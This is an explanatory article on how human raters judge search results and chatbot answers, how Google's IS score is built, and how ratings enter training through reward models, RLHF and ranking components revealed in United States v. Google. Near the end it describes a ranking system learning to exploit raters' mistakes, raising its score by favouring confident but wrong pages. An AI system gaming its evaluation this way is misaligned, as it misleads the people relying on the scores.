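# Human raters in search and AI: how their ratings measure quality and how they enter training

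## What human raters do and the ways their ratings can reach a system

No program can fully check the quality of what search engines and AI chatbots produce. Software can count how many words a web page shares with a query, but a page can share many words with a query without helping the person who typed it. The companies that build these systems therefore pay people called raters, usually through an outside vendor, to judge samples of search results or AI outputs against written guidelines. A rating is one rater's recorded judgement, either a score for one item or a choice between two.

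The practice is older than the web. In the 1960s Cyril Cleverdon, a librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, ran a series of experiments to find out which way of indexing research papers worked best. The experiments produced a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of questions, and a list of human judgements about which documents were relevant to which question. Researchers reused this material for decades, since anyone could score a new search method with it without calling the judges back. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which applied the method to collections far too large to judge in full. Its organisers pool the top-ranked documents from the competing systems, and assessors judge only the pool.

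Cranfield and TREC used relevance judgements to compare systems. Researchers in the same field also tried using such judgements to change what a system did. In relevance feedback, a person marks some results as relevant or irrelevant, and the search system uses the marks to run an improved query.

### The people and the screen

Google worked with about 16,000 search raters, about 7,000 of them in North America, according to its public overview, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). Together they spoke more than 80 languages. Outside vendors employ them, and they must pass a test on the guidelines.

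The workforces behind chatbots vary more. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, about 200 people in the United States rated chatbot answers, and the data vendor Scale AI checked the quality of their work. Its successor, *HelpSteer3* (2025), drew on more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has trained chatbots, describes the buyer's side of a ratings contract. The developer and vendor agree on long instructions that cover many unusual cases, and the vendor then delivers ratings in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. A smaller contract of this kind costs around $500,000.

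Google's 182-page handbook for search raters, *General Guidelines* (2025), describes the rating screen in some detail. The rater logs in to a website and clicks a button labelled "Acquire if available". A task appears, often with instructions that apply only to that project. A map shows where the user was when they typed the query. The results appear below the map, in some tasks in two columns, with sliders for the ratings. The rater opens the pages, sets the sliders, marks duplicates, adds comments and clicks "Submit". Raters who lack the expertise for a query can return the task. The handbook's examples of hard queries include one about cortisol secretion and another about a Minecraft mod. Raters are supposed to set aside personal taste and judge on behalf of people in their own region.

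A chatbot rater's screen looks more like a chat window. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, which Lambert reproduces, the worker chats with the model, receives two answers and marks which one is better. The worker can also add notes and grade the conversation as a whole.

### Three formats

The simplest format is a score. Google's raters place a page on a scale from Lowest to Highest quality. For chatbot answers, Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale, from 1 for an incorrect or unhelpful answer to 5 for an excellent one that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful". A developer can compare scores across different questions, but some raters are more generous than others, so one may give a 4 where another gives a 3. For this reason, the contractors for *HelpSteer* worked from guidelines that defined every level of every scale.

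In a side-by-side test, the rater compares two sets of results or two answers to the same prompt. Many tasks also ask how strong the preference is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, describes raters choosing among four strengths, from "significantly better" to "marginally better". Other developers use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice. People often find comparing easier than scoring, but a comparison is only relative. If both answers are wrong, the rater can still prefer the less wrong one, which is then recorded as the winner.

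In the last format, raters rewrite the answer. Some of the Llama 3 data includes an edited version of the better answer, which ranks above both originals. For *HelpSteer3*, three to five people commented on each answer, and a separate group then edited the answer using those comments. Editing takes more work than clicking a rating, but it gives the developer an example of a good answer, which a score or comparison does not.

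### One rating, four uses

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is safe to refreeze raw chicken that thawed overnight in the fridge. A rater sees two answers, one from the version now in service and one from a candidate to replace it. Both are correct. The candidate's answer is longer and adds a list of precautions, and the rater marks it "slightly better".

The most modest use the developer can make of the ratings is measurement, which changes neither version of the chatbot. Suppose the test covers 500 prompts with three raters on each, and 795 of the 1,500 ratings favour the candidate. The developer records a win rate of 53%. Anyone with the spreadsheet can find the chicken rating and work out exactly what it contributed. If the rater had chosen the other answer, the win rate would have been 52.93%.

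Now suppose the team releases a candidate only if raters prefer it. With the same 53% result, the team releases the candidate and users get a different chatbot. A reviewer could remove the chicken rating and check whether the decision changes, which would happen only in a near tie. But the rating did not affect the released model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because the developers had fixed them all before the rater saw an answer.

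Using ratings only to choose between versions can still shift the product towards the raters' tastes. For example, raters may slightly prefer longer answers. If the team tests two candidates each month, one that writes slightly longer than the current version and one that writes slightly shorter, the longer one will tend to win. After a year the chatbot will be noticeably wordier, even though no learning algorithm has processed a single rating.

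Selection conveys little information, though. A choice between two candidates conveys at most one bit, so a year of monthly choices conveys at most twelve. By comparison, the training dataset of *HelpSteer2* (2024) has 10,681 prompts, each with two rated answers. Selection can also only produce systems that engineers thought of building. However, a company can make many choices. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 4,781 launches for 2023, along with a policy of launching only changes that the company can show to be improvements. Ratings are one of several inputs to those decisions. Google also asks its raters why they prefer one set of results, and an engineer who reads their reasons can design the next candidate to suit them. Lambert describes a similar practice at AI laboratories, which pick a few evaluations and work to raise their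 scores, so evaluation and training become closely linked.

Training differs from the other uses because a learning algorithm uses the ratings to change the model's parameters. Many ratings are never used this way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a rule that kept only pairs where one answer was "better" or "significantly better", so Meta would have discarded the chicken rating. In its early work, Anthropic instead reduced its eight-point scale to a choice between two answers, so a slight preference counted as much as an overwhelming one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), another NVIDIA dataset, collected three to five judgements of each pair, kept the three that agreed most closely, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose five raters judge the chicken answers on a scale where 1 means the candidate is much better and 5 means it is much worse. Our rater gives a 2, three others give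 a 1 and the last gives a 4. The procedure keeps the three 1s and discards our rater's 2, even though our rater agreed with the majority about which answer was better.

The best-known way to use ratings in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a language model that can already answer questions, usually because developers have trained it to imitate answers people wrote. Rewritten answers are useful for this training. Developers then collect preference comparisons, in which raters judge one answer to a prompt to be better than another.

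They use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected (the formula is in the discussion of InstructGPT). The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen. A statistical review with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats the raters' choices as noisy, partial observations of a hidden measure of what people want, which the reward model is meant to estimate.

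The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes several answers to each of a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times without anyone reading the answers. As the chatbot changes, its answers become less like the ones the raters judged, and the reward model scores them less accurately. When training its earlier model, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta therefore gathered new comparisons on the latest version before each round. Some developers now skip the reward model and use the raters' comparisons to adjust the chatbot's parameters directly.

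If the chicken rating survived the filters, it sits in a training file, where an auditor could find it. Its effect on the chatbot is harder to trace. The rating shifted the reward model very slightly in favour of whatever set the preferred answer apart, which might have been the precautions, the list format or the length. Which of these the reward model learned to favour depended on thousands of other comparisons. The effect may appear in answers on related subjects, such as leftover rice, or unrelated ones, such as tax returns. A developer could in principle retrain everything without that one rating and compare the two chatbots, but the ordinary randomness of training would probably hide the difference.

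Finally, the developer can use the rating to build an automatic rater, a model that gives ratings in place of a person. A reward model is already close to being one. *Llama 2* notes that, once trained, it can "automate preference decisions". The developer can also write instructions for a general-purpose language model and revise them until its ratings match human ones on a test set. The chicken rating is then one of the human ratings in that set. It is easy to find there, but its effect on the finished automatic rater is as hard to isolate as it would be in any other trained or tuned model.

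Automatic ratings are attractive because they are much cheaper than human ones. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one human preference rating at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one from a leading AI model at less than a cent. A developer can buy at least a hundred automatic ratings for the price of one human rating and use them to measure, select or train. A modest number of human judgements may end up steering a huge number of automatic ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while automatic ratings are consistent but biased. If an automatic rater tends to score long answers too highly, for example, the same bias will affect every batch.

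### Raters and users

Ratings from paid raters are distinct from user interaction data, which Google also collects by recording what people click, hover over or return from. In live experiments, Google turns on a change for a small share of users, usually starting at 0.1%, and compares their clicks, abandoned queries and time to click with those of a control group.

Ratings and clicks miss different things. *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes a rater's task for the query "carrot cake recipe". The rater considers whether the instructions are easy to follow and looks up whether the author has any standing as a cook. Clicks don't capture these judgments, because people click on a recipe before they know whether it works. But the rater has to guess what somebody else wants, and judges the recipe without baking the cake.

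Many chatbots ask ordinary users for explicit ratings, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers and asking which is better. Choosing between two answers looks almost exactly like a paid rater's task. Lambert points out that a company may use these choices to train future models or only to compare existing ones, depending on the application. The same is true of paid raters' choices, and neither group can tell from a side-by-side screen which of the four uses a rating will serve.

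Outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers say about how ratings are used, and developers tend to talk about measurement. Google, for example, has long maintained that ratings do not directly affect how a page ranks. Such a statement could mean only that a page does not move up or down because a rater gave it a certain score, or it could also mean that the ratings are not used in training. Under either reading, a company could still use ratings to choose which version of a system to release, and truthfully say that the ratings were measurements.

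## How Google uses raters to measure search quality

Google combines its search raters' judgements into an information satisfaction (IS) score from 0 to 100. Much of what outsiders know about the score comes from *United States v. Google*, the antitrust case over the company's search business. On 18 October 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified that the company measures search quality in several ways and that IS is the most important. Google sets an annual goal for raising the score. Its plan for 2021 included a separate goal for emerging markets such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria.

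The score depends heavily on the rater handbook, which defines what counts as a good result. Nayak described the handbook as, in a sense, the "product spec" for search. A new definition could therefore change the score even if search stayed the same. Google (2023) simplified the definitions of one of its two main scales that November but said the update involved no foundational shift. The September 2025 edition also changed little, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

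### Choosing queries and working out what they mean

Google starts with a sample of queries. For the overall score, it wants a sample that represents everything people type into the search box. To test a particular change, it may draw just a few hundred searches of the kind the change affects.

Every query in a rating task comes with a locale, meaning a language and a country, such as English (US). Some tasks add a town or city. The location makes no difference for [how does gravity work] (Google puts queries in square brackets), but it decides the answer to [coffee shops near me]. A person who types [verbena] in Austin, Texas, may want a popular restaurant of that name, while someone in Flint, Michigan, almost certainly wants the plant.

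Before rating anything, raters must work out what people mean by the query. Google sorts the possible meanings by how many users have them in mind. For [apple] in the United States, the computer company is the dominant meaning and the fruit is a common one. [mercury] has no dominant meaning, since many people want the planet and many others want the chemical element. Meanings that almost no user has in mind, such as an overheated pet for [hot dog], are called "no chance" meanings. What people mean by a query can also change over time. People searching for [iphone] in 2007 wanted the first model, but people searching for it today probably want the latest, so raters assume that users want current information unless the query suggests otherwise.

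Raters who don't understand a query can look it up on Google, but they must not rate a page highly just because it ranks near the top of the results. Otherwise, the existing ranking would influence the ratings Google uses to judge that ranking.

### The Page Quality scale

Raters use two main scales. One of them, Page Quality, measures how well a page achieves its purpose, independent of any query. The rater receives a web address and rates the page on a slider with five named grades (Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest) and a half-step between adjacent grades, for nine possible ratings.

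The rater first asks what the page is for, and then whether it could do harm. A harmful, deceptive or spammy page gets the Lowest rating, however professional it looks. The rater grades any other page on how well it achieves its purpose. A Medium page may be unremarkable but free of faults, or may mix good features with mild faults. A Low page falls short in some important way, for example because its creator put little effort into it.

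Because the standard depends on a page's purpose, very different pages can earn the top grade, Highest. Google's examples include a page about influenza on a respected medical website, an error page with an original cartoon, and "Henri 2, Paw de Deux", a film student's video about his mother's cat.

To grade a page, the rater considers the effort, originality and skill behind the main content, and its accuracy if the page is informational. The rater must also research the reputation of the website, and of the author if someone else created the content. The website's claims about itself count for little, so a rater checking IBM might search for [ibm -site:ibm.com], which finds pages about IBM but excludes those on ibm.com. Traffic figures don't count as evidence of reputation, because a popular site can be unreliable.

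Google applies stricter standards to topics that could affect people's health, finances or safety, which it calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics. A site's reputation on these topics depends on what experts think of it. In one example from the handbook, a question-and-answer page about chest pain and smoking gets the Lowest rating. One of the replies suggests that it is fine to keep smoking and that aspirin can deal with the pain.

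Much of Page Quality rating is a matter of judgement, and Google tells raters not to agonise over it. Raters should choose the lower grade when torn between two, and the middle grade when torn between three. The first rule probably lowers ratings a little, but this has a limited effect when Google compares two versions of search, because it affects both. Sharing a rule for close calls should also make raters agree more often.

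### The Needs Met scale

The Needs Met scale, which Google simplified in 2023, measures how helpful a result is to people who type a given query in a given place. It has five named grades, with in-between ratings such as Highly Meets+.

- **Fully Meets** applies only when nearly everyone who types the query wants the same specific thing and the result provides it. The Amazon website fully meets [amazon]. No result can fully meet [knitting], because some people want patterns and others want videos or instructions.
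- **Highly Meets** is for a very helpful result, and is the best possible grade for most queries. A query can have many such results. For [trader joes] in Charlotte, North Carolina, both the chain's website and a list of its three local shops qualify.
- **Moderately Meets** is for a result that is helpful without being very helpful.
- **Slightly Meets** is for a less helpful result, or for a helpful result that addresses an unlikely meaning of the query. A good page about the Mercury, a British aircraft from the Second World War, would fall here for [mercury].
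- **Fails to Meet** is for a result that is useless to all or almost all users. If someone in Anaheim, California, searches for [batman], a page about the Turkish city of Batman fails.

The same result can rate well on one scale and poorly on the other. In one of Google's examples, the query is [how many octaves on a guitar] and the result gives the number of octaves on a piano. The landing page is a good source on pianos, so it gets a Page Quality rating between Medium+ and High. But the result is useless to someone asking about guitars, so its Needs Met rating is Fails to Meet.

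A very poor page usually gets low ratings on both scales, since a scam or a page of gibberish doesn't help anyone. Google makes an exception when the user clearly wants one particular website. That website gets Fully Meets even if its quality is terrible, because Google accepts that people may search for any site they like.

Some results, such as a weather forecast or a calculator, answer the query on the results page. If most users would not click any further, the rater judges only the content shown there. For an ordinary link, the rater has to open the page it leads to.

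### From grades to an IS score

According to Nayak, raters judge individual results, and Google combines those judgements into a score for each query, then combines the query scores into a score for the whole set of queries.

The trial also revealed how much each position on the results page counts. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, presented slides for the plaintiffs about IS4@5, a version of the metric that covers the top five positions, including both ordinary links and special features such as answer boxes. The first position has a weight of 1, and the next four have weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

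Suppose someone searches for [symptoms of dehydration]. The first result is an excellent medical page, which we can score as 1. The next two are partly helpful and score 0.5 each. The last two are useless and score 0. To get the score for the query, we multiply each result's score by its weight, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the weights:

(1 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/5 × 0) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 1.417 ÷ 2.283 = 0.62

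On a scale of 0 to 100, that is about 62. If a change to the ranking swaps the first two results, the score falls to about 51, even though the user still sees the same five pages. Under these weights, the first position accounts for 44% of the query's score, and the fourth and fifth together account for only 20%. If a feature such as a weather box takes the first position, the ordinary links below it share the remaining 56%.

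This example is only illustrative, because Google has not published the full formula, including how it turns the grades into numbers and how it combines several raters' judgements of the same result. The role of Page Quality is also unclear. Nayak described relevance and reliability as the two major pieces of IS, but he also described page quality as a separate metric with its own yearly goal.

To give the court a sense of scale, Nayak estimated that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point. The loss would be limited because many queries have no Wikipedia page in the top five. Where there is one, another page would move up to replace it, and the score would fall only by the difference between the two.

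A half-point difference is also an average over many queries. In a set of 500 queries, a swap like the one above, which lowers one query's score by 11 points, lowers the average by only about 0.02 points. It would take about 23 such swaps to lower the average by half a point.

Google also uses IS to compare itself with Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Edward Fox, an expert witness for Google, reported that Google was ahead by 3.9 points, give or take 0.3. That is nearly eight times what Nayak said Wikipedia adds to Google's score. But Oard argued that the true gap was smaller, partly because of how Google showed the results to raters.

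Some years before the trial, Google decided to run all its rater experiments with the mobile version of search. The device can change which result is best. Someone who types [bank of america] on a phone may well want a cash machine, while someone at a desk probably wants online banking. Nayak recalled an old study in which about 6% of queries leaned towards mobile and another 6% towards desktop, with no real difference for the rest. Even so, an internal Google document from August 2020 described the two search engines as comparable on desktop.

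Another document from 2020 described two ways of showing Bing's results to raters. In one, Google copied Bing's results pages without giving Bing the user's location, and Google scored much better. In the other, both search engines had the location, but Bing's page included maps and listings while Google's had only links. Neither method showed raters what a real user of both engines would see. Comparisons between two versions of Google avoid most of these problems and can be more precise. When Fox compared two versions of Google's ranking, the margin of error was 0.12 points, about a third of the margin in the comparison with Bing.

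### How many tests lead to a launch

According to Google, its raters perform millions of sample searches. In 2023 about 9,000 of the 16,000 raters worked outside North America: 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 1,000 in Latin America. Besides judging results, some raters check spelling corrections by deciding whether the original query contains a mistake and whether Google's proposed correction is right.

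Google made more than 4,725 improvements to search in 2022. In 2023 it launched an average of about 13 changes a day and ran about 26 side-by-side experiments for every launch. This ratio is only a rough guide to how many ideas fail, because engineers can test several versions of one idea and some changes may need other kinds of test.

Data scientists, product managers and engineers review the evidence from ratings and live experiments before deciding whether to approve a change. Changes also go through privacy and legal reviews.

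The scores are also useful before engineers have a change to launch. In a deposition that Oard quoted at the trial, Nayak said his teams often look at queries with low IS scores to find out what search is missing. A low score can give engineers the idea for a change, and they can use further ratings to check whether it worked.

### Why Google doesn't rely on clicks

Google has far more clicks than ratings, and it can collect clicks without hiring anyone. When a lawyer asked Nayak why the company uses raters, he gave the example of clickbait. People click on a sensational headline out of curiosity, even when the page is poor. If Google ranked pages by clicks, it would promote more pages like that.

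Nayak testified that in Google's experiments, page quality is slightly anticorrelated with clicks, at least for small changes. When Google demotes clickbait, some users go looking for it, and the live experiment makes the change look like a failure. A rater who opens the page and researches the website can see that the change was an improvement.

Clicks are also uneven. Rare queries get few or none, so a handful of careless clicks can be misleading. A page published this morning has had no chance to collect the clicks that older pages have built up over years. Users can also click only on pages that Google already shows them. But Google can ask a rater to judge any page for any query, including results from a system that no user has tried yet.

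Google had an interest in making these points because the importance of user interaction data was disputed in the case. Oard, on the other side, argued that Google's expert had substantially understated the data's benefits. But Nayak also told the court that Google uses clicks and that they are important.

When ratings and clicks disagree, Google needs some reason to believe the raters. It can't just cite the handbook, because the handbook is Google's own opinion of what a good page is.

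### Does a higher score mean more useful search?

Nayak admitted that for years people at Google believed "almost as an article of faith" that raising scores like IS made search more helpful. The company eventually ran a study to check. It could not observe helpfulness directly, so it used growth in searching as a proxy, because people who find search helpful should use it more often and for more kinds of tasks.

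The study found that people searched more when results got better, as measured by IS. Nayak called this remarkable because Google doesn't announce most changes to its rankings and hardly anyone notices them. The study also reported the effect of making search one IS point worse, but Google's lawyers redacted its size.

Within the range that Google tested, the relationship looked linear, so a one-point change had about twice the effect of a half-point change. The analysts warned that this might not hold for much larger changes. If search became a lot worse, for example, it might pass a point where users left in much greater numbers than the linear relationship predicts.

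The study is good evidence that IS measures something users care about, and it doesn't depend on raters' opinions about their own work. But usage is an imperfect proxy for quality, because bad results could raise it in the short run, even if they drive people away later. A person whose first search fails may try three more. Without the redacted figures, outsiders also can't tell how much usage one IS point corresponds to.

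The study also concerned average scores over many queries, which can follow usage quite well even if the ratings are wrong for certain kinds of query. Google's staff seem to have understood this limitation. Oard quoted a 2021 internal document in which staff called the metric "an approximation of user utility" and urged colleagues to look for other evidence of real value to users.

### What raters tend to get wrong

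Other internal Google documents in Oard's slides identified particular weaknesses. However, the slides contain only short extracts, which Oard chose to support his side of the case.

A 2018 document warned that raters may not understand technical queries. A rater who knows nothing about a programming error can check whether a page mentions it, but probably can't tell whether the proposed fix works. Raters can return tasks they aren't able to judge, but only if they realise this, so a confident, well-written page with the wrong answer could easily get a good rating.

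The same document warned that raters can't accurately judge how popular anything is. This is a problem for the Needs Met scale, which partly depends on popularity. To decide whether a meaning is dominant, common or unlikely, the rater has to estimate how many people have it in mind. This is easy for [apple], but a rater working alone would have trouble with [ada], for which the handbook lists the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association and the American Diabetes Association as common meanings. Clicks are much better evidence of how many people want each meaning, since they come from the people who typed the query.

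Raters also undervalue fresh results. According to a document from 2021, they don't always pay enough attention to freshness, or they don't know what was happening when the user searched. The delay between creating a task and rating it makes freshness harder to judge. For boxes that show information such as weather forecasts or share prices, Google tells raters to assume that the contents are up to date, because the task may be hours or days old by the time they see it. Otherwise they would mark down a forecast that was correct when Google captured it. But the same instruction prevents them from catching a box that was already out of date when Google captured it.

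One of the documents gives the example of the query [nice pictures]. People who type it usually want attractive images, but on the day of an attack in Nice, France, most wanted news and pictures from the city. Google had a system called Instant Glue that processed the previous 24 hours of user interactions with a delay of about ten minutes, and it could then remove the usual block of images. A rater who received the query a week later, with no mention of the attack, might well have marked the removal as a mistake.

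## What the Google antitrust case revealed about ratings as training data

Google has mostly described search ratings publicly as a way to measure quality. Evidence from *United States v. Google* shows that the company also used them for training. By the time of the trial in 2023, Google had trained at least six components of its ranking system on ratings.

Raters were a side issue in the case. The two sides were arguing about how much Google's enormous store of data on clicks and other user interactions improves its search results. To work that out, their experts had to establish what data each component of the search system was trained on, and ratings were among the sources.

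### What Google has told the public

The earliest relevant statement is a 2018 tweet by Danny Sullivan of Google. The tweet has since disappeared and is known only from other people's accounts. Jennifer Slegg, who writes about search, had asked him whether Google used rater data for machine learning, and he replied, "We don't use it that way." According to Marie Haynes, who writes about how websites can rank higher in search, Sullivan also compared raters that year to restaurant diners who fill in feedback cards.

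In his blog post of 4 August 2020, Sullivan used the heading "Ratings are not used directly for search ranking". He explained that the web has hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages, so people could never rate them all regularly. He wrote that ratings, in aggregate, help Google measure how well its systems work, but he didn't mention training.

Google revised the rater handbook two years later. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (2022) quotes part of the change log, which begins with "refreshed language" to match a new public overview. In that overview, Google repeated that no single rating or rater "directly impacts" how a page ranks. But Haynes reports that the July 2022 handbook also included a new sentence telling raters that Google uses ratings to improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results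 for different searches".

The sentence is in the PDF that Google issued in March 2024, and Google kept it word for word in the September 2025 edition. *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026*, a guide from the website TheGuideX, still treats that 182-page edition as current.

On its own, Google's sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that engineers study the examples to find out where search goes wrong, or that a learning algorithm trains on them. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)* quotes a similar phrase from Google, "positive and negative examples of search results", and takes it to refer to machine learning. The court evidence makes this the more likely interpretation.

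Google's shorter statements leave out the examples. On 16 November 2023, one day after Oard's slides for the trial, Google announced another handbook update and reminded readers that ratings "don't directly influence ranking". In a blog post introducing the handbook, Google says that ratings don't directly affect a page's position but do measure how well search works. Someone who read only these posts would have no reason to think that a learning algorithm ever processed a rating.

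### Six components that learned from ratings

One of Oard's slides lists six ranking components and the data that Google used to train them. He adapted it from a courtroom exhibit by Edward Fox, Google's expert, so the descriptions come from Google's side, although Oard chose the extracts and shortened all of them.

| Component | What it does | How ratings entered its training |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Tracks how often users click each result for a given query | Google chose the parameters of its formulas to maximise IS ratings |
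| RankBrain | Ranks results with a machine-learned model | Google fine-tuned it on IS ratings |
| DeepRank | Ranks results with a model based on BERT, a language model from Google | Google fine-tuned it on IS ratings |
| QBST (query-based salient terms) | Identifies words that matter for a query | Ratings trained the step that integrates its output into the ranking |
| Term weighting | Estimates how much each word matters | Ratings trained the step that integrates its output into the ranking |
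| RankEmbedBERT | Matches queries and pages by meaning | Google trained it on ratings along with documents, queries and click logs |

The most surprising entry is Navboost, Google's best-known system for using clicks. It is essentially a large table of what users clicked for each query over 13 months of searches. Ratings help determine how much different clicks count, but they don't alter the clicks recorded in the table.

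Suppose Google scores a page by counting the clicks after which users stayed, then subtracting some multiple of the clicks after which they came straight back. Page X has a sensational headline, with 100 long clicks and 80 short ones. Page Y has 70 long clicks and 10 short ones. If each short click costs 0.2 points, X wins by 84 to 68. If each costs a full point, Y wins by 60 to 20. Raters who open both pages prefer Y, so for this query the higher penalty produces a better IS score. Google can repeat the comparison over a large set of rated queries and keep whichever penalty gives the best average. The penalty then applies to every query, including ones that no rater has seen. (The formula here is invented, since Google's real ones are secret.)

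Google has too few ratings to cover the web, and relying on clicks rewards clickbait. By tuning the formula with ratings, Google can use clicks on a huge scale while correcting for some of their faults. Nayak made a related point in a call with Google's lawyers and one of its experts. According to the notes, published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them and they are a poor guide to users' experience.

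RankBrain and DeepRank used ratings differently. Google first trained these models on a large dataset, then fine-tuned them on ratings, which means it continued training them on this smaller, more specific dataset to adjust what they had learned. Oard's extracts omit the larger dataset, but it probably included clicks, because Fox chose these models for an experiment on the effects of user data.

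For QBST and term weighting, the ratings trained what the table calls the "ranking integration". Google calculates more than 100 raw signals, which are numbers describing a page or how well it fits a query. It combines these into broader signals and then into a final score. The integration step presumably determines how much QBST or term weighting contributes to that score. If so, the ratings influenced how much weight Google gave to QBST's output, but not which words QBST treated as important.

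The table shows that Google used ratings in training, but not how many ratings were behind each component or how much worse each component would be without them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the table how heavily the ranking depended on ratings.

### What the court found about RankEmbed

The strongest evidence concerns RankEmbed and its later version, RankEmbedBERT. Under questioning in October 2023, Nayak described their training data as a combination of clicks, queries and raters' scores of web pages. The judge relied on this testimony in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set out the remedies in the case on 2 September. According to the opinion, the two main sources of data are a sample from 70 days of search logs and "scores generated by human raters", the same scores Google uses to measure the quality of its ordinary search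 results.

In other words, the same kind of rating served both measurement and training.

RankEmbed converts the query and each page into a list of numbers called an embedding. It arranges these so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. To see how well a page matches a query, the system multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results, an operation called a dot product. Suppose the query [red wine on carpet] becomes (0.9, 0.1), a page about cleaning rugs becomes (0.8, 0.2), and a page about French vineyards becomes (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same:

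- Rug page: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
- Vineyard page: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The rug page ranks first even if it never mentions wine or carpet. When raters give a page like this a high score, training can adjust the model to bring the embeddings of the page and the query closer together. Because the same model produces all the embeddings, those of other pages about removing stains are likely to move too.

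According to testimony cited in the opinion, Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and got better results. Nayak testified that RankEmbedBERT had a very strong effect, especially on rare, long-tail queries, for which Google has few clicks. The notes of his 2025 call describe RankEmbed as extremely fast and good on common queries but sometimes poor on rare ones. They also mention a sample from one month of searches, whereas the opinion gives 70 days. The testimony about rare queries concerned RankEmbedBERT, the later version, so the two accounts may describe different models.

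RankEmbed is also used outside the main search engine. The call notes link it to FastSearch, which quickly retrieves web pages for an AI model to use in its answers. Google offers FastSearch to cloud customers and uses it in its Gemini chatbot app. A search rater's rating of a page about rugs could therefore slightly affect which sources a chatbot uses to answer a question about wine stains, although the rater was not asked to judge a chatbot.

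### Signals that engineers fit to raters' labels

Ratings may have shaped much more of the ranking system than these six components. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes from another call with Google's lawyers and expert. The engineer, Hyung-Jin Kim, had worked on Navboost for many years and founded Google's page quality team.

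According to the notes, engineers craft almost every signal by hand, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank. Kim considered a signal "hand-crafted" if engineers can understand and adjust it, so that they know what to fix when something breaks. This includes signals fitted to data. For most signals, engineers take relevant data and run a regression, a statistical procedure for finding the formula that best fits the data. Kim's examples of relevant data were the content and structure of web pages, users' clicks, and labels from human raters. Engineers look at the data and choose the midpoint of a curve manually only in the extreme case.

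The notes mention one kind of formula in particular, an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the raw signal, m is the value of x at which the score reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose x is the number of reputable websites that link to a page, and Google's raters found 20 of 100 pages with two links helpful, 50 of 100 with four, and 80 of 100 with six. The best fit is m = 4 and k = about 0.69. A page with five links then scores 0.667, even if no rater has looked at it.

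If one rater had marked one of the four-link pages unhelpful instead of helpful, the midpoint would move from 4 to about 4.03. The score for five links would fall from 0.667 to 0.663, and the score for four links from 0.5 to 0.496. The page that the rater judged would lose exactly as much as every other page with four links. With millions of ratings instead of 300, the shift would be far smaller.

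In the example, the raters' labels are assumed to be the outcome the regression predicts. This is the usual role of labels, but it isn't explicit in the notes. The notes are also a summary of a conversation and don't identify which signals used ratings, so they are weaker evidence than Nayak's testimony. Still, they suggest that training on ratings was an ordinary part of building signals at Google.

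### Does training on IS exaggerate Google's lead?

Fox and Oard drew different conclusions from this. Google's lawyers had asked Fox to test how much search quality depends on the amount of user interaction data available for training. He first measured Google's lead over Bing at 3.924 IS points. Google then retrained six components, apparently the six in the table, with less user data. The retrained version differed from the original by 0.113 points.

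Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that user data accounts for about 3% of the gap. The margin of error for the retraining result was 0.117, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 0.23 points. Even 0.23 points would be only 6% of the gap, so on this evidence Google was ahead mostly for other reasons.

One of Oard's objections was that Google was "teaching to the test". Google trains its ranking system on IS ratings and Bing doesn't, so a comparison that uses IS will make Google's lead look larger than it is.

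This argument has some merit. If raters consistently make a certain mistake, a system trained on their ratings will tend to copy it, and other raters who make the same mistake will reward it. For example, raters may overrate confident pages about technical problems they don't understand. Google's system could learn to rank these pages first, which would raise its IS score without helping users. Bing would then score lower relative to Google, even if its results were more accurate. Testing on fresh queries wouldn't solve the problem, because the new raters would make the same mistakes.

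Testing the system on the same queries Google had used for training would create a related problem, because the system could do well partly by fitting those particular ratings, including the careless ones. Testing on new queries would avoid this. Oard's slides refer to results for a "training" query set, so the experiment seems to have used more than one set, but the slides don't show which set produced the 3.924 figure.

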